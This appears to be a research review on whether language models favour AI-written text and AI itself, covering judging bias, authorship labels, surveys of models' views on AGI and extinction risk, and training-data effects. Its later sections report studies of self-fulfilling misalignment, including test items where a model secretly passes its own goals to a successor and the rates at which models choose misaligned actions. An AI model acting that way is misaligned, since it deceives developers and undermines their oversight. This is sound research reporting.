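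*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no such preference when a language model scored documents for their relevance to a search. The model did not score human-written documents higher after another model had rewritten them. Relevance depends mainly on what a document is about, so style can affect these scores less than it can affect a choice between two descriptions of the same thing.

### A shared taste

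If models prefer model-written text, each might simply be favoring its own. Laurito and colleagues' design makes it possible to check, because the same five models both wrote and chose. For each kind of item, the results form a table with five writers and five choosers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three tables from 21,828 recorded choices and split each cell into parts:

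y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is how often chooser j picked writer i's text over the human's, μ is the overall average, a_i is the general appeal of writer i's text, and b_j is chooser j's general liking for model-written text. The term [i = j] is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference a model gives its own writing. The remaining noise is e_ij. In a complete table, γ is the average of the five cells where a model judges its own text minus the average of the other 20.

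For products, those averages are 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. To see how easily chance could produce it, Żatuchin recalculated the premium for all 120 ways of pairing the five writers with the five choosers, treating each pair as the same model. In 29 of them, it was at least as large. Across all three tables, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

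The combined test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3 points. The film summaries come closest to showing a premium, at 5.4 points (p = 0.07), but they are also the noisiest of the three sets. Any such premium is small compared with the shared taste. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

The shared taste may be even stronger than these percentages show, because models often pick whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. In the runs that recorded position, order alone typically decided about 40% of the items. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency favors neither author, but it pulls the results toward 50%.

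Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and therefore has a business interest in whether models share the same tastes. But the underlying counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

Familiarity may explain why models agree. Żatuchin cites Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), who found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, no matter who wrote it. Models trained on similar data can probably predict each other's prose easily. Other tests of self-preference give mixed results. Żatuchin reports that Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favored their own answers and nine marked them down.

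### What an AI label does

The preference can reverse when models are told, correctly or not, who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this in *The human-authorship halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each, giving it only a plain telling of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

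The researchers then asked 556 people and 13 models which of two versions better matched the intended style. Some comparisons had no labels, some named the true authors and some had the labels swapped. GPT-4's version won this often:

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define the bias as the result with swapped labels minus the result with true ones. The bias is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models, about 2.5 times as large. On Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, it is 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models. All 13 models showed a larger bias than people, with h ranging from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

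These figures overstate the effect of adding true labels to unlabeled texts. Swapping labels moves the human label from one text to the other, so the difference combines the effects of losing that label and gaining it. Compared with no labels, true labels reduced GPT-4's share by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 points among models. Every labeled pair had one AI text and one human text, so the experiment can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for people.

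The original labels also gave the human side an advantage, since they credited Queneau, a celebrated author, and his translator, while the other side was labeled "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" and an unnamed human. The models' bias was about the same size each time, so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

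One exercise, a lipogram, has an objective standard because the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when the texts were correctly labeled, and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31. The numbers are small, but the models' choices changed with the label even though counting letters would have shown which version was faulty.

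When choosing between Wright's translation of a Cockney monologue and GPT-4's version, models picked GPT-4's in 9 of 39 runs when it was correctly labeled and in 35 of 39 when it was labeled as human-written. Their explanations changed too. With true labels, they praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's translation, but when the labels were swapped, one model called the same text "nearly incomprehensible". The models gave these explanations after choosing, so the comments show how they justify the bias, not what causes it. Haverals and Martin suggest, without testing either idea, that post-training on human ratings teaches models to defer to people, and that training text often mentions AI-written content alongside criticism.

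People show the same reversal on more ordinary writing. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people compared human and AI versions of rephrased texts, summaries and persuasive arguments. They had little preference without labels, but with labels they favored the version labeled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

More recent work suggests that a label's effect depends on the document. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude gave a text about chess a higher score when the label credited a rival model, while Gemini gave another text a lower score when it had such a label. A large penalty on literary exercises may therefore not apply to every kind of writing. Żatuchin also cites Chae and colleagues (2026), who found that merely telling a model it wrote a text changes the score it gives.

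### Liking the prose and distrusting the label

A model can prefer model-written prose and still rate a text lower when it is labeled as AI-written. Without a label, the model can judge only the words, while a label also brings in whatever the model has learned to associate with AI authors. Similarly, a wine drinker may prefer the cheaper bottle in a blind tasting but the more expensive one when the prices are visible.

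Haverals and Martin found both effects in one experiment. In their second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises and judged one another's versions against Queneau's, making 17,596 choices in total. They picked the model-written version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The unlabeled preference for model prose was much weaker than for product descriptions, perhaps because Queneau was an accomplished stylist, and true labels reversed it.

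A rough calculation suggests that true labels would weaken the stronger preferences that Laurito and colleagues found for GPT-4's text, but not reverse them. In the first Queneau study, true labels cut the odds that models would choose GPT-4's text to about 43% of their unlabeled value. In Laurito and colleagues' study, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, or at odds of about 8.1 to 1. Multiplying by 0.43 gives about 3.5 to 1, or 78%. The same calculation gives 61% for GPT-4's abstracts and about 50% for its film summaries, so the label would offset the preference for films but not for products. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different models and labels may affect advertisements and literary exercises differently.

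In blind choices, models favor AI-written text more than human judges do. But a model can make these choices without knowing that AI is involved, so they show a taste in prose rather than an opinion of AI. The label experiments are better evidence of an attitude toward AI, because they keep the text the same and change only what the model believes about its author. They show a bias against AI, at least as a writer of literature.

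### Judging applicants by their views on AI

In an early, informal experiment, a researcher tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 favor people who speak well of AI. The models scored résumés that each listed three publications, drawn at random from 14 on AI governance. In one version, the researcher edited the titles to sound favorable to AI, for example by replacing "AI misuse" with "AI overregulation". Other résumés opened with a statement for or against AI. Neither change made a detectable difference to the scores, which were averaged over 20 responses to each of 20 résumés.

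The design could detect fairly small effects. Varying first names between male and female, instead of changing the titles, revealed a very slight preference for women. The design would probably also have detected a strong tendency to reward or punish applicants for their views on AI.

The result covers only two models, which developers have long since replaced. All the résumés listed work on AI governance, so the test could not show whether the models preferred applicants who work on AI to those in other fields. No applicant competed with a machine. The test also would not have detected a model that was enthusiastic about AI but judged applicants on their qualifications.

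## What do models say about AI's benefits, dangers and regulation?

The simplest way to find out whether models favor AI is to ask them survey questions. The answers are stated preferences, so they may not match how a model ranks careers or places bets, but they can be compared directly with surveys of the public and experts.

### Attitudes to artificial general intelligence

In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) gave seven models and 337 people the same 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some questions were about how exciting, trustworthy and safe AGI seems, or what it would do for healthcare, education, poverty and the climate. Others were about jobs, privacy, inequality and isolation, or about whether people could control AGI and whether it might come to dominate them.

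Respondents answered on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers into one score, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The models answered on three consecutive days around New Year 2024, and the people answered once, in the following weeks.

| Respondents | Average score | Change over the three days, per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.12 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.11 | 0.05 |
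| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 3.96 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.78 | 0.18 |
| PPLX-70B-Chat | 3.55 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 3.52 | 0.10 |
| Bard | 3.32 | 0.31 |
| 71 people, from a futurist community | 3.09 | – |
| 134 people, from a Serbian university network | 3.07 | – |
| 132 people, from a Serbian university network | 2.75 | – |

On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, the models average 3.77 and the human samples 2.97. Every model scored above neutral, while people were just below it. Bojić and colleagues also divide the scores by 5 to express them as percentages. This makes people look mildly positive at 59.4%, but a neutral score on this measure is 60%, because the lowest possible score is 1 rather than 0.

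The human samples are a weak baseline. All three consisted of volunteers, and Serbia was the most common country of origin even in the futurist community. In both university samples, the largest age group was 18 to 24. The questions were in English for the models and translated into Serbian for people, so the translation could explain some of the difference.

The mix of men and women in each sample may also have affected the scores. The lowest-scoring sample was mostly female, while 57.5% of the other university sample were men. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that British men were consistently more positive about AI chatbots than women were.

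Every model nevertheless scored higher than every human sample, including the futurists, who might be expected to like AGI. It is therefore fairly credible that these models score higher than people, but the size of the gap is less certain. Bard scored only 0.23 points above the futurists, and its own answers changed by more than that in three days. The human samples differed by up to 0.34 points, so a different group of volunteers could have changed the gap noticeably.

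The full results from Bojić and colleagues give little support to a link between commercial interests and how positive a model is about AI. The three models from OpenAI and Google average 3.74 and the other four 3.79. Bojić and colleagues point out that GPT-4, the most positive model, comes from a company whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, while the open-weight Mixtral was among the least positive. However, Mistral-7B, the small model on which Mixtral builds, scored almost as high as GPT-4. In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, an account of how the study came about, Bojić says that it did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation.

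The same account dates the journal version to April 2026, which makes the results look newer than they are. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the scores are better evidence about the first generation of chatbots than about current ones.

### Hope and fear in one score

A single average also hides whether a respondent sees both benefits and dangers. Suppose someone strongly agrees both that AGI will cure diseases and that it is dangerous. The first answer counts as 5 and the second as 1, because agreeing with a negative statement lowers the score. The average is 3, the same as for someone who has no opinion on either. Bojić and colleagues report only overall scores, so a model's 3.77 could come from mildly hopeful answers to everything, or from very hopeful answers about medicine and worried answers about control.

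Psychologists have scales that measure positive and negative attitudes toward AI separately. The Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence scale has two items on acceptance, such as "I trust artificial intelligence", and three on fear, such as "I fear artificial intelligence". The longer General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which influenced Bojić and colleagues' questions, has 12 positive and 8 negative items. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which reports an experiment on people, describes both scales. Giving them to a model takes some care because one positive item expresses interest in using AI "in my daily life", which a model doesn't have.

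People often feel both hope and fear about AI. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a single scale from fear to hope, many of them would be near the middle, next to people who don't care about AI.

The British figures also show how much the human baseline depends on the subject. A public that is neutral about AGI, which is still a prediction, may be quite warm about chatbots, which are familiar and useful. The sample probably overstates that warmth, because the researchers recruited it through an online panel on which 93% had used a chatbot. Among the British public, the figure was 58% in 2026, according to an Ipsos study for the BBC that the researchers cite.

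Researchers have studied models' views on AI less than their views on other subjects. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), most studies of models' attitudes deal with politics and public opinion. Much of the evidence on models' views of AI's dangers comes from informal polls and one large preprint.

### Is extinction "likely"?

In one of the informal polls, on the website Qualia Garden, about 89% of 38 models disagree that AI is likely to cause human extinction, compared with 54% of 961 people. The poll is small and has not been peer reviewed. If the 961 people answered at a different time, or were not typical of any population, their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks today. Even so, 13 or 14 of the 34 models that disagree would have to change their answers to close the gap.

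The poll doesn't separate respondents who see a substantial risk of extinction from those who see almost none. "Likely" normally means a probability above one half, so a respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 20% must disagree that it is likely, as must one who puts it at 0.1%. This makes it hard to conclude that the models are much less concerned about extinction than people are, though their answers give that impression.

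A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 20% has to reject the statement that extinction is likely, even though that estimate is four times the median of 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose that 54 of 100 people put the risk at 1% and the other 46 at 60%, while 89 of 100 models put it at 20% and the other 11 at 60%. The median model's figure would be 20 times as high as the median person's, but the poll would show exactly the reported percentages, and the models would seem far less worried. The real distributions are unlikely to look like this, but the poll can't rule it out. The poll does suggest that fewer models than people think extinction is probable.

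On another item on the site, however, many of the same models endorse donating money to reduce the risks from AI. This is consistent with rejecting "likely", because a precaution can be worthwhile even against an improbable disaster. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, whether the chance started at 60% or 6%.

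Agreement with the donation item may not reflect worry about AI, because assistants might approve of donations to almost any respectable cause. It would show a particular concern about AI only if the models endorsed these donations more readily than, for example, donations to prevent pandemics.

### What number do models give?

Asking for a probability avoids the trouble with "likely". For the preprint *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena asked 241 models the AI researchers' question. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a brief explanation. Kauk ran every query five times and used no system prompt, so the models answered as their default personas.

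The models' median was 10%, and their answers were much closer together than the researchers'. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers answered between 0% and 70%. About 95% of the models were therefore below the researchers' mean of 16.2%. Given the models' narrow spread, at most three of the 241 can have answered 50% or higher, so almost all of them would also have to reject "likely".

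Part of the models' agreement comes from averaging. Kauk used the mean of each model's five runs, which reduces random variation, while each researcher answered only once. The preprint's reliability figures imply that single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 percentage points instead of the reported 4.6. Even 5.8 points is only about a quarter of the researchers' 23.

The 241 models agree, but they may not have reached their conclusions independently. In 18% of the explanations, models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. He also warns that models may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. A user who asks several chatbots for a second opinion would get similar numbers and might take them for a settled estimate.

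Some kinds of model give higher risk estimates than others. The estimate for a typical model rises from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) to 13.2% at $16. More expensive models tend to be more capable, although price is only a rough guide. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, about 12% where a comparable American model would give 10%. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's estimate, though it raised the upper end of its range.

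The question about causes offered four choices: malicious use by people, competition between companies or states, accidents in organizations, and loss of control over the AI. Loss of control accounted for 88% of the answers and competition for 10%, while almost no model chose malicious use. A model biased in favor of AI could have blamed its users by choosing malicious use. However, the outcome the models were asked to explain includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which already suggests a loss of control, and Kauk had no human answers to the same question for comparison.

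### Higher numbers in informal polls

Opper is a website that puts questions to panels of models. Its poll *What is your p(doom)* had five models choose among eight ranges for the probability that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose 26–50%, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1–10%. In a larger Opper poll, models on a panel of 50 gave their own figures instead of choosing a range, and the site summarizes the result as 10% to 20%.

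Neither poll is peer-reviewed. In the smaller one, a single changed vote would have removed the majority for 26–50%. Still, that range is far above nearly all the estimates in Kauk's preprint, so the difference needs an explanation.

One possibility is that the models took the arrival of superintelligence for granted. In the larger poll, Nemotron 3 Ultra set out its reasoning in numbers. It gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2035, a 70% chance that superintelligence follows within five years, and a 45% chance that superintelligence then leads to doom:

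0.80 × 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.252

Its answer was therefore 25%. The same model's answer to a question about what superintelligent AI would do if it existed should be 45%, which is in the range that three of the five models chose. Kauk's question was about "future AI advances", without specifying how far the technology would get.

The ranges may also have influenced the answers. In justifying their choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that estimates above 10% were too high, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that estimates below 25% were too low. Each figure was a limit of the range that the model had picked.

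The larger poll's question covered a broader outcome, "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks". GPT-5.1 gave 10% to 20% for a catastrophic outcome by 2100 but 7% to 12% for an existential one. Much of the difference between this poll's results and Kauk's median may therefore come from how each defined doom.

That poll also told models not to repeat anyone else's estimate. Grok 4 still supported its answer of 10% by citing a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and gave the survey's median as 10%. The median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, although the survey asked several versions of the question. Estimates like this partly repeat what experts think, and not always accurately.

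### Compared with whom?

Whether 10% sounds worried depends on whose estimate it is compared with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures in the field, from 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, estimates 20%. Yann LeCun considers the probability effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

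Forecasters give lower estimates of the risk than most of the people on that list. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, including about 3 percentage points from AI. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the total at about one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI.

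| Comparison | Estimate | A model at 10% | A model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Effectively 0% | More worried | More worried |
| Metaculus users, mean | About 3% | More worried | More worried |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | More worried | More worried |
| Toby Ord | About 10% | About the same | More worried |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | Less worried | More worried |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Less worried | More worried |
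| Audience at a Harvard event, mean | 50.5% | Less worried | Less worried |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | Less worried | Less worried |

The estimates don't all describe the same event. The Metaculus figure excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so it should be lower than an estimate that includes those futures. Some of the individual estimates have no deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that differences in timeframe and in the meaning of "doom" make the figures hard to compare.

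The median researcher is probably the most useful benchmark, because Kauk used the same question and a few extreme answers can't move a median much. By this measure, the typical model's estimate of the risk is higher than the typical expert's, though the model isn't necessarily wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about those ideas. Experts disagree about whether that makes the models' estimates better informed or just more influenced by one side of the debate.

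The polls did not ask about nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so a model that puts the risk from AI at 10% may be pessimistic about catastrophes in general. Its answers about other dangers would help show whether it singles out AI. The Metaculus users and Ord disagree about the total risk, but both attribute about three-fifths of it to AI. A model that put AI's risk at 10% would single out AI more than they do if it put the total at 12%, and less if it put the total at 30%.

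### Regulation, copyright and a pause

There are good surveys of people's views on AI policy, but hardly any comparable polls of models seem to exist. The polls described earlier show that most Americans want more regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to examine how such views relate to trust. The survey covered mild measures, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as banning advanced AI.

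Bullock and colleagues found broad support for regulation. People were more likely to favor restrictions if they saw greater risks or trusted the government more, and less likely if they had more trust in AI companies and AI systems. A model that expressed great trust in AI and also favored strict rules would depart from this pattern.

The explanations in Opper's five-model poll offer some indirect evidence about regulation. Each includes at least one of regulation, capable institutions, international norms or slower deployment among the things that could lower the risk, and none presents rules as an obstacle to progress. This doesn't amount to support for a particular law or for a pause, and the models were explaining a probability, not choosing a policy.

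A model that favors regulation may also cite it as a reason to worry less about AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro justified an estimate below 10% by predicting that early failures would give people time to put "robust regulatory frameworks" in place. Kimi K2.5 also treated regulation as helpful, but it listed effective regulatory coordination as only one of several uncertainties and chose 26–50%.

Copyright would be a more revealing subject, because AI companies gain from training models on other people's work, while the writers and artists may lose income. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train on copyrighted material without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favor, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners.

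The respondents came largely from mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is wide enough to serve as a benchmark. A model that opposed training without consent would agree with the majority of both groups, while one that supported it would agree with a minority of practitioners and almost nobody else. Supporting it would be a clearer sign of a lean toward the AI industry than any estimate of extinction risk, because a model could give a high p(doom) and still defend the companies' use of copyrighted books.

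Bojić and colleagues' questionnaire also covers AGI's effect on employment, but the combined score doesn't separate views on employment from hopes for medicine or fears about control. A model could be optimistic about AI overall and still expect it to put many people out of work.

### Reassuring or worried?

The answer differs from item to item:

| Subject | What models say | Compared with people |
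|---|---|---|
| AGI in general | 3.77 out of 5, in models from 2023 | More positive than three volunteer samples |
| Extinction as a likely outcome | 89% disagree | More reassuring than the 54% of people who disagree |
| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | 10% for the median model | More worried than the median researcher, less than the mean |
| Main cause of such a disaster | Loss of control over AI, in 88% of answers | No human figures for the same item |
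| Donations to reduce AI risk | Many models in favor | No clear benchmark |
| Regulation | A reason for hope, in five explanations | No sign of a departure from public support |
| Copyright and jobs | No separate results | Unknown |

Models give reassuring answers when asked for an overall feeling or the most probable outcome, and worried answers when asked how large the risk is or where it comes from. These answers are compatible, and some of the AI experts in the Pew survey also combined optimism with a fear of too little regulation. The models resemble these experts more than they resemble enthusiasts who dismiss the danger or opponents who see little besides danger.

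However, that resemblance combines results from different sets of models. The positive views of AGI come from seven models from 2023, the 10% figure from 241 mostly newer models, and the remarks on regulation from five models. To show that any one model holds all these views, a study would have to ask the same model all of these questions.

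## Does their training push models toward fear of AI or enthusiasm for it?

Many people expect models to fear AI because so much of their training text is about murderous machines. Others expect enthusiasm because the text also includes a lot of marketing. Researchers have tested parts of the first idea, but mainly by studying how models behave when they play an AI character, not what they write about AI.

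### The case for fear and the case for enthusiasm

In films and novels, intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet turn on people. AI-safety researchers write detailed essays on how a system might deceive its developers or resist shutdown, and journalists report on harms that AI has already caused. A model learns to predict all of this in pretraining. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes the worry that models play whatever role best fits the prompt, so stories like *The Terminator* may be teaching them to misbehave.

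Trabelsi and colleagues argue the opposite to explain why models recommend AI so often and overestimate salaries in AI jobs. They argue that public discussion increasingly links AI with growth, innovation and future value, so models learn to treat AI as a sign of promise. Investment newsletters, course brochures and company announcements often describe AI this way. They suggest that three other things strengthen the tendency: developers tell models that they are AI assistants, human raters reward ambitious and agreeable answers, and text written by models becomes training data for later ones, which narrows the range of views.

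Their experiments don't test these explanations, and some fit the results poorly. The system prompt in the recommendation experiment contained no mention of the model being an AI, so a reminder of its identity can't be the cause, although post-training may have left a lasting effect. There was no opinion of AI in the questions for the models to agree with. Recycled text would strengthen whichever view already dominates, which could just as well be fear.

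A general preference for exploration and growth might explain some of the recommendations. Trabelsi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that models giving everyday advice tend to favor exploration and growth over kindness and connection. A model with that preference would often suggest a fast-growing field, whether or not it was AI.

Trabelsi and colleagues also cite an anonymous paper under review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (2026), for the finding that models recommend AI more often when a question contains superlatives and refers to the present, as in "the best fields right now". Articles about current trends use the same language and often feature AI, so models may have learned from these articles to give AI as their default answer. But the effect of wording does not show whether the habit comes from pretraining or post-training.

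The arguments for fear and enthusiasm could both be right, depending on the question. A model might sound promotional when asked about promising careers, because the question resembles a trend article, and alarmed when asked about human extinction, because that question resembles a safety essay. The results so far suggest this pattern. If this explanation is right, the tone of the passages most like the question matters more than the average tone of the training text.

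### How much of the text is about AI?

The best available count of AI discussion in training text comes from experiments by Tice and colleagues. They needed a version of their training text without this discussion, so they wrote a program to filter it out. The program flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, or about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, and 7.9% of the text for midtraining, a later phase that uses higher-quality material.

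These figures probably overstate how much of the text is about AI. The program removed any document containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "transformer", which can also mean an electrical device. It also removed documents with both a term for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous", even if the two were unrelated. Tice and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and many of the flagged documents concern biology, ecology or government.

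Their own limit on how much text to remove also influenced the total. They labeled 529 documents by hand, including 230 about conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, then adjusted the list of terms to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training text. The final list removed 9.3%.

The program does not measure tone either. It flagged most documents because they mention an intelligent entity alongside a negative word, so its flags do not show that most writing about AI is hostile. One of the removed documents praises AI for diagnosing cancer and helping people who cannot speak, then warns against using it badly. Another reports on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. A third is a podcast transcript that predicts "genocidal conflict" between humans and another species as intelligent as they are, but more of the transcript promotes a networking course.

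No published study seems to have measured how much pretraining text is favorable to AI and how much is hostile. Tice and colleagues describe natural examples of well-behaved AI as rare, but that is an impression from a small set of documents gathered largely by searching for science fiction and safety writing. Their web text also predates 2023, so it misses most of what people have written since ChatGPT appeared.

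Studies of public discussion are a poor substitute for studies of training data. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) analyzes newspaper articles and posts by verified Twitter users, and acknowledges that these sources do not represent the population. Models also learn from many other kinds of text, such as manuals, fan fiction and computer code. The study does illustrate why counting whole documents can mislead. Because newspaper articles often cover several subjects, it kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, an average of 84 words. When it used complete articles instead, fewer of the resulting topics were specific to AI.

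### What a model could learn from a story about a dangerous machine

Suppose the training text includes a story about a ship's computer that kills the crew to avoid being switched off. A model could learn how an AI character behaves, and then behave that way when it plays an AI. It could also learn that people are afraid of such computers, or learn to answer "yes" when asked whether AI is dangerous.

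Only the last is an attitude toward AI. Each can occur without the others. A model may know how a villain acts without acting like one, or act like one while assuring users that AI is safe.

A model can know how a misaligned AI would behave without behaving that way itself, as Tice and colleagues found when they checked their test on GPT-5.2. The test asks a model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action. When they told GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time. When they asked it what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked the harmful action 99% of the time.

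What a model has learned about people's beliefs can influence its answers about AI. Some models cited experts or surveys when they estimated the risk of extinction. If those models were repeating human opinion, essays on AI safety and news stories about the surveys would have influenced their estimates more than films about killer robots.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that training models on predictions of misalignment could help cause it. For example, a powerful model that learns to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals itself. Turner called for researchers to measure this effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale and, if the results were promising,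 persuade a company to try them on a large scale.

A commenter on Turner's post suggested training a small model on gloomy essays and stories, then checking whether it became more misaligned. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that the more interesting question was whether the effect would stay strong if researchers scattered such text through the much larger pretraining data.

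If Turner is right, warning about dangerous AI could itself be dangerous. Critics made this complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that it has theoretical reasons for not being very concerned. Turner himself told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

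Tice and colleagues ran what they call the first controlled study of the idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. The models had the same design and similar training text, except for its content about AI. Of the four main versions, one was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text and included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

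The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor can make the successor follow its developers' goals or secretly share the model's own. The researchers invented documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but not for the 1,503 based on a textbook, so the textbook questions test whether the models learned anything beyond the situations in the documents.

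Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The documents about badly behaved AIs affected the model only in the situations they covered. They made it less likely to choose well there, but a 51% rate of misaligned actions does not show a consistent preference for them, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time.

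Comparing models trained on ordinary text with models trained on filtered text is closer to the original worry, because nobody wrote the ordinary text for the experiment. The comparison suggests that existing discussion of AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed friendly, neutral and irrelevant documents as well as hostile ones, so the comparison can't show that hostile text is responsible. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

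The order of the answers could also exaggerate the difference. As in the choices between human and model prose, a habit of picking by position pulls scores toward 50% when each question appears in both orders. Tice and colleagues found this habit strongest in the model trained on ordinary text. Suppose that the two models would otherwise behave alike, choosing the misaligned action 31% of the time, but that the model trained on ordinary text picked by position alone in an extra share b of cases. For its score to reach 45%,

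0.50 × b + 0.31 × (1 − b) = 0.45

This gives b ≈ 0.74, so position would have to determine nearly three-quarters of the answers to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely, but position may explain part of it.

The filtered model also scored higher than the ordinary model on undesirable traits, such as manipulativeness, in a personality test. Tice and colleagues think it answered more randomly because it had learned too little about how an AI behaves. Removing discussion of AI from training may weaken a model's picture of AI rather than improve it.

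### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the main versions the same post-training, which used about 2.15 million example conversations followed by more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from documents about well-behaved AIs. Most of that advantage remained after post-training, but most of the differences on the personality test disappeared.

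After post-training, the model that had learned from the documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining unexpectedly behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has clearly learned what it is. If so, frightening stories in the training text could help developers produce a safer assistant. But the benefit depended on timing, since some of the models that received the documents only late in training remained more misaligned afterward.

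Timing mattered for good examples too. Before post-training, documents added near the end of training changed the models' conduct more than documents spread throughout it, though the late set was about a tenth the size. This weakens any argument based on the overall balance of writing about AI on the internet, because a developer can outweigh much of that writing by choosing what the model learns from last.

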